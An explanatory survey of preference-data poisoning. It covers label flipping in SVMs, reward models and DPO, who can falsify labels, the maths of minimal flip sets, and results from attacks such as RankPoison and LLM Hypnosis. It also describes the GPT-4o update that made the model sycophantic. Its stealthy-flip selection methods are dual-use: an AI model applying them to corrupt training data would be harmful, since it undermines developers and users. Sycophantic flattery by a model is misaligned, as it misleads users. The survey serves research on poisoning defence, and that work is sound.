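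These shares may not carry over to larger systems. With the RBF kernel, ALFA had to flip an average of 8% of the labels in training sets of 100 examples, 11% in sets of 200 and 13% in sets of 300. The classifiers also did not all start from a low error rate, and one that is already wrong on a third of its test examples needs a smaller increase to reach 50%.

The experiments show that resistance to random errors is a poor guide to resistance to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues tested the correction that Biggio and colleagues had proposed and found that it handled random label flips but still performed badly under ALFA. The two groups later worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2014), which again uses approximate methods because the exact search takes too long.

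The same kind of search works on spam data. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, attacked a linear classifier trained on Spambase, a public collection of emails described by 54 numerical features. Their attacker tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the classifier each time and measures its performance on separate validation data. The attacker keeps the most harmful flip, then repeats the search on the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is practical for a small linear classifier.

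Paudice and colleagues, who also propose a defence that relabels suspicious examples, found that 20 flips multiplied the average error on Spambase by 4.5. The same attack multiplied the error by 2.8 on a breast cancer data set and by 6.0 on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. The researchers did not compare the attack with random flips, so these results don't show how much of the damage came from choosing the labels well.

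They assume that the attacker knows the whole training set, its features and the learning algorithm, and can flip any label. They call these assumptions unrealistic in practice and intend them as a worst case. A spammer who reports mail to Gmail knows far less than this attacker.

### Who can falsify a preference?

Several kinds of people can supply false preference labels to a language model's developer, and they differ in how much of the data they can see and which labels they can change.

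A paid annotator sees only the pairs that the developer assigns and can reverse only those labels. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the comparisons equally, one dishonest contractor would have supplied 2.5% of them. An annotator who can also write the prompts has more power, which Rando and Tramèr used to plant a jailbreak trigger.

If reward models respond to flipped labels as SVMs do, a dishonest annotator would do the most damage by lying about pairs where one answer is obviously better. But other annotators would usually pick the better answer, so the lies would stand out wherever the developer collected a second opinion. Lies about close pairs would look like ordinary disagreement, though they would probably do less harm. This is a guess, because reward models differ from SVMs in many ways.

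People can contribute to a public dataset without having any relationship with the developer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 preferences taken from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. Each preference compares two comments on the same post. The dataset's creators treat the later comment as preferred if it has the higher score. They draw no conclusion when the earlier comment scores higher, because its lead may only reflect the extra time it was visible.

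Under this rule, a manipulator can use false votes to add wrong pairs to the dataset or remove right ones, but not to reverse a pair. Suppose a bad comment has a score of 12, and a better one posted before it has 15. Four extra votes for the bad comment would create a false preference. If the later comment already leads, pushing the earlier one ahead would only remove the pair. The votes also have to arrive before the creators collect the data.

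The operator of a training platform is in a much stronger position. Many developers train models with other people's software, and some upload their preference data to a service that does the training for them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider a platform that secretly alters its customers' data. The attacker could have built the platform or tampered with an open-source one. Entezami and Naseh point out that TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training, had more than 8 million downloads, though they don't suggest that anyone has tampered with it.

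In their experiment, the customer wants a model that produces less hate speech. The platform runs a classifier over the customer's preference pairs to find those that involve hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of these pairs, leaves the rest of the data alone, and trains the reward model on the result. Entezami and Naseh report the accuracy of two small reward models, one built on DistilBERT and the other on GPT-2:

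| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The shares refer only to the pairs the platform targeted, so the poisoning rate for the whole dataset was lower. Even when the platform reversed every targeted pair, accuracy fell by only 6.7 percentage points for DistilBERT and 3.3 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figures don't fall steadily, which suggests some of the differences are noise. A customer who saw an accuracy of 63% and had no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect an attack. But these reward models are weak by current standards, and a drop of several points might be easier to notice in a better one.

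The platform comes closest to the all-knowing attacker in the SVM experiments, since it sees all the data and can change any label. But an operator who controls the whole training process has no particular need to flip labels, because they could alter the finished model directly. Flipping makes more sense for someone who can change only the data-preparation code, or who wants the rest of the training to look normal if the customer inspects it.

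Ordinary users can also supply preference data by rating a chatbot's answers. They are in a similar position to the spammers who reported mail to Gmail, except that they can also influence the text they rate. Entezami and Naseh describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which malicious users put trigger words into their prompts so that the words enter the preference data collected from their conversations.

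*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two responses, one of which contains a false claim. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model produces the false claim and a thumbs-down if it produces the other response. When the developer later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat the claim to people who ask ordinary questions. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

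This is data injection, because the attacker decides what the model writes as well as how to rate it. The prompts are strange, so rereading the conversations could reveal the attack. The result shows that a model can learn false information from ratings, but a commercial chatbot might not, because its developer may filter the ratings, limit how many any one user contributes, or mix them with a lot of other data.

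### What happened when OpenAI trained on users' ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

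Nobody attacked GPT-4o, and the users who gave these ratings were presumably honest about what they liked. The ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and it did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

The case still matters for poisoning because it confirms that ratings from the public helped train a model with hundreds of millions of users. It also shows that a developer can miss the effect of such ratings before release. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

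No developer appears to have publicly reported a malicious attack on the preference data of a deployed language model. The Gmail campaigns are the closest known case, and they targeted a spam filter. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a developer may not notice a small number of false preferences and has little incentive to disclose any it finds.

### How many of the labels still come from people?

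Human annotators are no longer the only source of preference labels. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic used human choices to train for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they had a language model compare answers using a list of written principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) still lists human feedback as a training method, along with this approach.

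The Chinese company DeepSeek relied less on people to train its R1 model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), automatic checks supplied the rewards for mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. For general requests, the company used reward models meant to capture human preferences. But another DeepSeek model made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model, judging each pair of answers several times.

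Developers rarely publish the number of human comparisons they use, so it is hard to say what share of a current model's feedback comes from people. The number may also be a poor measure of human influence, since a reward model trained on a modest set of human choices can score millions of answers.

AI feedback prevents a dishonest annotator from directly falsifying the comparisons that a model judges, but it also concentrates control over the labels. One contractor among 40 can falsify a few percent of the comparisons, whereas someone who can change the judge's instructions can affect every label it produces. The judge may also have been trained on human preferences, and false choices in that data could affect the labels it produces for training the next model.

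## What does one flipped preference do to training?

A dishonest annotator who reverses one label changes one term of the loss that the developer minimises. In a linear reward model or a simplified form of DPO, this shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far. Researchers have used this to study how many flips an attacker needs and which flips take the least effort.

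### A constant change in the gradient

Inside a reward model, the language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · f(x, y)

Here f is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The reward model is linear if training changes only the weights.

For one preference pair, let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer. The chosen answer leads by w · d points, so the pair contributes a loss of −log σ(w · d). If an annotator swaps the label, the loss becomes −log σ(−w · d). For any number t, log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, so the flip adds exactly the lead to the loss:

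loss after the flip = loss before the flip + w · d

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The gradient of w · d is d, which does not depend on w, so the flip shifts the gradient by d throughout training.

An honest label's push on the weights weakens as the model learns the pair. If the model gives the honest choice a probability of p, the honest label pushes the weights in the direction of d with a strength of 1 − p, and the false label pushes them the opposite way with a strength of p. When p is 90%, the flip replaces a push of 0.1 in the right direction with a push of 0.9 in the wrong one. When p is 50%, both pushes are 0.5, and the flip again changes the push by a total of 1.

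*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the corresponding result for DPO with log-linear models. A log-linear model also describes each answer by fixed features f, and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^(θ · f), where θ is the list of weights. When DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, everything about the answers cancels except their feature difference d, and a flip shifts the gradient by β · d.

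Given this result, a dishonest annotator may not do the most damage by lying about easy pairs. In a linear model, a pair is easy if d has a large component along the current weights, so flipping its label pushes the weights hard against what the model has learned. But a close pair can also have a large d, if its answers differ in ways that the current weights ignore. Flipping that pair pushes the weights just as hard in another direction. An attacker who wants to teach the model something new might therefore do well with close pairs, where a lie is also harder to notice.

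### One feature and ten thousand pairs

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and annotators preferred the harmless answer in 8,000 of them. The model's only feature is 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones. Training then sets the feature's weight to log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which gives the harmless answer an 80% chance of being preferred.

An attacker now flips 500 of those 8,000 labels, or 5% of all pairs. The harmless answer wins 7,500 pairs and loses 2,500, and the weight falls to log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The model now gives the harmless answer a 75% chance of winning, down from 80%. The attacker would have to flip more than 3,000 labels, over 30% of the dataset, to make the weight negative.

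The gradient gives the same numbers. Before the attack, the gradient at weight w is 10,000 × (σ(w) − 0.8), which is −500 at a weight of 1.10. Each flip adds 1 to the gradient, so 500 flips bring it to zero at that weight, which is where training settles.

An attacker can shift a feature's weight much more easily if the feature is rare. Suppose a second feature records whether an answer recommends a certain brand. The only pairs that differ in this feature are a few extra ones, labelled by the attacker, in which both answers are equally harmless. No honest label contradicts the attacker, so a single pair sets the sign of the brand's weight. Without a penalty on large weights, the weight would grow without limit. With a penalty of half the squared weight, one pair gives the brand a weight of 0.40, which is a larger change than 500 flips made to the weight for harmlessness, and ten pairs give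 it 1.63.

Rare words gave attackers the same advantage against SpamBayes, because few honest messages contained them. If five honest pairs had favored the answer without the brand, the attacker could have made the brand's weight positive by flipping three of them or adding six false pairs. Flips alone cannot change the weight of a feature that is the same in both answers of every existing pair, whereas a spammer who writes whole messages can introduce any word.

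### Flips that add up to a target

Real reward models have thousands of features, and flipping a label to change one weight usually changes others too. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose unwanted effects cancel out.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a problem of adding vectors. The attacker chooses the weights that the finished model should have, and g is the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. Each possible flip i adds a known vector vᵢ, equal to β · dᵢ in log-linear DPO. Training ends at the attacker's weights if the flips cancel g exactly:

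sum of vᵢ over the flipped pairs = −g

The attacker wants the smallest set of flips that satisfies this equation, though for some targets no set does. The problem is hard because each preference must be flipped completely or left alone. With a single feature whose differences are whole numbers, it includes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

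An attacker may settle for getting close to the target weights. If the flips leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the trained weights end up within ε/m of it, where m measures how sharply the loss curves. This guarantee needs a loss with a single lowest point, which Yang and colleagues ensure by penalizing distance from the starting model's weights.

They also derive a lower bound on the number of flips. They assume that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so two answers can differ by at most 2 and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs

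number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. In the one-feature example, with β set to 1, the bound for a weight of 1.10 is 250 flips. The true number is 500, because each feature difference there is 1 and not 2.

The loss is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the number of similar pairs in the dataset roughly doubles both the gradient at the same target and the bound. When the target conflicts with the honest data, the attacker therefore needs a certain share of the labels, whereas the rare brand required only a fixed number.

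A small β may do little to protect a model, although the bound seems to imply that it would. Yang and colleagues note that if g stays fixed, a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so the attacker may need more of them. But β also scales the honest labels' contribution to g, so lowering it weakens both the flips and the honest labels, and the number of flips needed may hardly change.

The bound is optimistic for the attacker because it treats all the flips as pushing in the same direction. A hundred flips of length 1 have a combined length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are all at right angles. Yang and colleagues give a stricter test that accounts for the greatest similarity between any two flips. If the target fails this test for a given number of flips, no attack of that size can reach it.

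Similar pairs can let an attack succeed with fewer flips, but they also make the right flips harder to find. One of the paper's two search methods builds the set of flips greedily. At each step, it picks the pair whose vector is most closely aligned with the remaining target, subtracts that vector and repeats. The researchers tested this method on 401 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with ten flips to find. It found more of the ten when the researchers chose dissimilar pairs than when they chose pairs at random. The method also ignores the sign of the alignment, so it can pick a flip that points away from the target.

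In a smaller test with 50 pairs, both search methods found all seven hidden flips, the greedy one in about 0.14 milliseconds. But the researchers had chosen the flips at random and calculated the target from them, so a solution was certain to exist. An attacker who starts with their own goal has no such guarantee. The model also had 768 features for only 50 pairs, which is very different from a full preference dataset.

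### The cheapest flips

Kusaka and colleagues simplify the attacker's problem by starting from an attack that already works and looking for a smaller set of flips that would produce the same reward model. In a linear model, the trained weights depend on the labels only through a sum of feature differences, so any two sets of flips whose feature differences add up to the same vector have the same effect. For example, if an attack flips two pairs that each have a feature difference of 1, the attacker could instead flip one pair with a difference of 2.

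To avoid the hard search over whole flips, they allow fractional ones. They imagine that several annotators label each pair and that the attacker can change the share who prefer the first answer. Let dᵢ now be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let zᵢ be the change in that share for pair i. The cheapest attack is then the solution to this problem:

minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|

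subject to: z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N = the same sum in the original attack

and every share stays between 0 and 1

This is a linear program, a type of problem that existing software can solve even when it is large. The attacker then rounds the shares to whole labels, which changes the reward model slightly. On artificial data with one annotator per pair, the error from rounding was about a tenth of the attack's effect when the dataset was large enough.

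The linear program has one unknown for each pair but only one equation for each feature. If there are many more pairs than features, many sets of flips satisfy the equations, and some are likely to use fewer flips than the original. On the artificial data, these smaller sets appeared once there were about five pairs per feature. Adding features while keeping the old ones and the same target adds equations, so it can never reduce the minimum number of flips an attack needs.

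Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on two real preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) and HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs). They started with RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flips labels to make a model write longer answers, and used it to flip 5% of the labels. They took the features from each language model before training, solved the linear program as if those features were fixed, and then trained the whole model with DPO. The table gives the share of flips saved and the increase in answer length compared with a model trained on clean labels. The number of pairs per feature is calculated from their dataset and model sizes.

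| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Increase in length: original attack, then cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25%, then 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29%, then 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44%, then 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163%, then 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108%, then 87% |
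| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55%, then 27% |

The reduction in flips grows steadily with the number of training pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attacker needs about 5,600 flips instead of about 8,000. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips needed.

The attack with 30% fewer flips was weaker for all three models on HH-RLHF. For the two Llama models, the drop was smaller than the uncertainty in the original result, so it may be noise. For Phi-3.5-mini, the effect on length halved, which is well outside the noise. The researchers do not report how RLHFPoison would have done with 30% fewer flips and no linear program, so it is unclear whether the linear program helped in this case.

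The paper describes the attacker as an annotator, but its method needs the whole labelled dataset and the freedom to flip any label in it. If 40 annotators shared HH-RLHF equally, each would label about 4,000 pairs. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 features, so a linear program limited to one annotator's labels would have more equations than unknowns, and there would probably be no smaller set of flips to find. The reduction in flips is more relevant to someone who controls the whole dataset, such as the operator of a training platform.

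### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker usually has to add more pairs than they would have to flip. A flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one, and its effect on the gradient stays constant, while the effect of an added pair shrinks as the model learns it. The table continues the invented example of 10,000 pairs, with a feature difference of 1 in every pair.

| Target weight for harmlessness | Chance that the harmless answer wins | Labels to flip | Pairs to add |
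|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 500 | 667 |
| 0 | 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| −1.39 | 20% | 6,000 | 30,000 |

In the last row, the finished model matches each added pair's label 80% of the time, so the pair has only a fifth of its full effect on training. The attacker has to add three times as many pairs as the original dataset contained.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of data injection for linear reward models and log-linear DPO in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They give the attacker the unusual power to write two answers with any feature difference. The attacker can then add many copies of a single well-chosen pair. The number of copies needed depends on how strongly the clean data conflict with the target, and is zero if training on the clean data alone would produce the attacker's model.

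In the invented example, being able to choose the feature difference would hardly help an attacker. The construction for reward models that Nika and colleagues use would need about 29,900 pairs instead of 30,000 to reach a weight of −1.39. Once the model has learned an added pair well, making the pair's answers more different reduces how much the pair moves the weight.

Their general results are upper bounds, which give a number of added pairs that is always enough. These bounds grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, for both reward models and DPO, and can be far higher than the number actually needed. For the last row of the example, one of the bounds for reward models is about 100,000 pairs.

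Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows linearly with the dataset, but the theorems don't prove that. Nika and colleagues have a lower bound for DPO, but its formula subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so for a large dataset the bound can fall below zero and become uninformative. The number does grow linearly in the one-feature example, where doubling the honest pairs doubles every number in the table. This doesn't apply to a feature that is absent from the clean data, because no honest pairs counteract the attacker's.

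Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. This is because their version of DPO adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the new weights and the starting ones. A more distant target incurs a larger penalty, so the attacker has to add more pairs to overcome it.

This is weak evidence that DPO is safer in practice. The ordinary DPO loss has no such penalty, and without it the lower bound behind the comparison disappears. Even with λ set to 1 and 10,000 clean pairs, the bound rules out nothing unless the target weights are more than about 53 units from the starting ones. Nika and colleagues argue that attackers' targets are often far from the starting model, but ran no experiments to measure this.

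### When the features change too

Developers normally train the whole language model, so the features change along with the weights. A flip still adds the chosen answer's lead to the loss, as it does with any reward model, but the gradient of that lead now depends on the model's current state. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a flip also changes during training in DPO with neural networks. An attacker can still calculate the vectors at the target, but flips that cancel the gradient there do not guarantee that training will reach it, because the loss may have many low points and training may settle in another one.

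Changes in the features could help or hinder the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues work out the worst case for the developer, in which the features change in a way that leaves the attacker with one equation to satisfy instead of thousands. The attacker might then need to flip very few labels. They consider this case too pessimistic, because several reward models may fit the labels equally well and training may not find the one the attacker wants.

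The rare-brand example is also simpler than a real language model. A real model represents a brand with features that it also uses for other things, so a false label about the brand would change the scores of unrelated answers, and honest labels on those answers would partly undo its effect. The attacker would probably need more than one pair, though still far fewer than to reverse a preference that most of the dataset supports.

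The formulas also describe a model trained until its loss can fall no further, but Kusaka and colleagues trained theirs for only three passes through the data. Their linear program was still useful when the whole language model was being trained. In five of the six cases, the attack with fewer flipped labels kept more than three quarters of the original attack's effect on answer length.

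## How many flipped preferences corrupt a reward model?

The number depends mostly on what the attacker wants. An attacker who flips labels at random to make the reward model worse usually has to flip 30% to 40% of them to do severe damage. Flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to make one particular answer score highly in one experiment, but flipping 10% fell well short in others. None of these attacks uses a trigger, so they change the scores on ordinary prompts.

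### Random flips

Random flips weaken a preference long before they reverse it. Suppose honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and someone then flips a random share η of all labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that a reward model trained on the result learns this probability instead:

p′ = (1 − η) · p + η · (1 − p)

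Rearranged, the formula shows how far the new preference lies from an even split:

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2η) · (p − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for A becomes 66%, and A's lead in score falls from 2.20 to 0.66. But A still scores higher, and with unlimited data it would do so at any flip rate below 50%.

Real datasets are limited, and a weaker preference takes more labels to learn. For a nearly even pair, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. Compared with no flips, that is about six times as many labels at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. The damage should therefore be slight at low flip rates and grow quickly at higher ones.

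Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found this pattern in one of the first careful measurements, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a small language model with DPO and used a larger reward model both to supply the correct labels and to judge the results, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% of labels flipped, and lost to it only at 50%.

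*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured the accuracy of reward models, which is how often they score the preferred answer higher. It trained four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on each of four datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had without flipped labels. The low end is worse than it sounds, because a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by guessing at random. The flips mostly made the models less confident, pulling their predicted probabilities towards 50%, as the formula suggests.

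Tests on newer models give similar results. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested reward models by best-of-N, in which the reward model picked one of 20 answers to each prompt. GPT-5 then compared that answer with the starting model's default one. The team also trained models directly with DPO. The table gives the win rates for the standard versions of both methods, on HH-RLHF conversations and summaries of Reddit posts.

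| Method and model | Data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | Conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | Conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
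| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | Conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

On average, the reward models lost 4 points when the first 20% of labels were flipped and another 10 when the next 20% were flipped. DPO lost 7 points and then another 10. In the worst case, which was Qwen on conversations with 40% of labels flipped, the reward model's choice lost to the default answer more often than it won.

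Other set-ups are less sensitive. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on Anthropic's HH data fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% when 40% of labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with random ones, which is milder than flipping them because some random labels are right. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised and to 75.7% with half.

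The flips in most of these studies came on top of mistakes already in the data. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels used to train language models are wrong. If 25% are wrong and an attacker flips 20% of all labels at random, the total rises to 35% rather than 45%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

### What accuracy misses

A reward model can change a good deal without losing much accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped at random. With 10% flipped, the smaller model, DeBERTa, lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, but it disagreed with the clean model on 11% of test pairs. So about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong, and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of this disagreement probably comes from retraining alone.

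The average lead of preferred answers fell much faster than accuracy. It halved with 16% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and with 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which is about 23 times larger. The formula above predicts halving at 25% for nearly even pairs and earlier for lopsided ones, so Gemma did better than predicted. This may be because the models trained for only one pass through the data, or because the 33% figure comes from a curve fitted to only five flip rates.

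Random flips also made the reward model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

### Promoting or demoting one outcome

An attacker with a particular goal can choose flips that push in the same direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, consider an attacker who wants to promote a target c, which might be a harmful answer or a product. With at most B flips, the attacker solves this problem:

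maximise: the share of other outcomes x for which r(c) ≥ r(x)

In a demotion attack, the attacker minimises the same share. The researchers made both tasks difficult by promoting the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

Their gradient-based method estimates how each flip would change the trained model. It replaces the share with the target's lead over the average outcome, because the share changes in jumps and gives a gradient nothing to follow. It also treats labels as numbers that can change by small amounts. In a linear reward model, flipping a pair with feature difference d adds d to the gradient, so the effect on the target's lead is roughly:

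change in lead ≈ −( f(c) − average f ) · H⁻¹ d

Here f(c) is the target's list of features, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The attacker flips the B labels with the largest useful effect. Because the attacker doesn't know the random weights training will start from, the method averages its estimates over several starting points.

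H has a row and a column for every weight, so the calculation is impractical for a large language model. Even for models that learned from video-game images, one approximation took about 12 hours per attack. Compressing each image to 20 numbers first was faster and worked better.

The rank-by-distance method is much simpler. To promote a target, the attacker finds the losing answers most similar to it and flips their labels so that they win. To demote a target, the attacker flips the labels of the most similar winning answers instead. Similarity can mean closeness in the raw features, in a model's internal features, or in the scores from a clean reward model.

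The researchers trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 30,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness. Using rank-by-distance to flip 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 pairs, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, with little loss of accuracy.

This result comes from a single run on data unusually favourable to the attacker. Many answers in the dataset are identical, so the attacker could flip the labels on many copies of the target or on answers very like it. Few honest labels counteracted the flipped ones, as with rare words in a spam filter.

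The method also worked after reinforcement learning. For a randomly chosen target answer, the language model's success rate rose from under 1% to 93% with 1% of labels flipped, and to 99% with 5% flipped.

Attackers needed far more flips in some other domains. The researchers also attacked models that score the movements of simulated robots, play in Atari games and product reviews from Amazon. For the robots Reacher and Walker, the best promotion attack reached a success rate of just over 50% with 10% of labels flipped, moving the target from last place to about the middle. But for another robot, Hopper, demoting the best movement worked almost every time with only 1% of labels flipped.

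The gradient-based attack usually did better on robot tasks, while rank-by-distance did better on reviews when the reward model was a neural network. An attack that doesn't need the gradient is easier for an ordinary annotator to carry out, but in most of the experiments the attacker can still see and flip any label in the dataset.

### Making answers longer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, gave the attacker a broader goal, which was to make a language model write longer answers without becoming noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost more to produce, and many companies charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, chooses the labels to flip in three steps:

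1. It finds the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer.
2. From these, it keeps the pairs to which a clean reward model gives the most similar scores, up to 25% of the whole dataset.
3. From the remaining pairs, it flips those with the largest difference in length, up to the chosen poisoning rate.

The second step makes the attack hard to notice, because flipping a pair with nearly equal scores barely affects the clean model's loss. The third step maximizes each flip's effect on what the reward model learns about length.

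The researchers flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a 330,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, and then trained the language model with PPO. For comparison, they also flipped 5% chosen at random from the pairs that passed the first step. They call this "Random Flip", but every flip favours a longer answer, so it is a cruder attack on length rather than random noise.

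| Measure | Clean labels | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average answer length after PPO, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Harmful answers after PPO | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes. RankPoison made the average answer 36% longer, compared with 17% for Random Flip, and the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 73% of test prompts. The reward model stopped preferring short answers but did not come to prefer long ones, and this was enough for PPO to produce longer answers.

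The reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict safety. Random Flip left the safety accuracy unchanged but almost doubled the share of harmful answers after PPO. The short answers in many of its flipped pairs may have been refusals. If so, the flips rewarded longer replies that complied with harmful requests.

Without the second step, the attack made answers much longer, at 116 tokens on average, but 16.7% of them were harmful. The attacker did not need a clean reward model for the filtering. With a separate harmfulness classifier instead, answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% were harmful.

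Flipping 1% of the labels failed to make most answers longer. RankPoison needed to flip at least 3%, and it became less effective above 5% because the second step left too few pairs with large differences in length. The attack made LLaMA-13B's answers 24% longer but had little effect on OPT-6.7B.

Exclamation marks, a rarer feature, were easier to teach, probably because the honest labels contained little evidence against them. When Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the rate at which they appeared in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

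### Clear pairs or close ones?

The experiments on support vector machines suggested that false labels on easy cases do the most damage, but reward models may behave differently. *Aligning to Illusions* compares flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest leads to flipping the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were flipped, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were flipped.

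This result is hard to explain. If a clean model scores two answers as nearly equal, the label is nearly random, and reversing it should change little. Other evidence doesn't support the result. Gao and colleagues tested noise that falls mostly on close pairs and found that it did about as much harm as uniform noise. With RankPoison, the reward model's safety accuracy was 69.0% when flips were restricted to close pairs and 65.8% without that restriction. So far, stealth is the only good reason for an attacker who wants general damage to prefer close pairs.

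Someone who wants to damage one quality of a reward model can look for the training pairs that contribute most to it. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for safety in reward models based on Llama-3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to identify 32 features related to safety. It then ranked the training pairs by how strongly the preferred answer showed safe features and the rejected answer showed unsafe ones.

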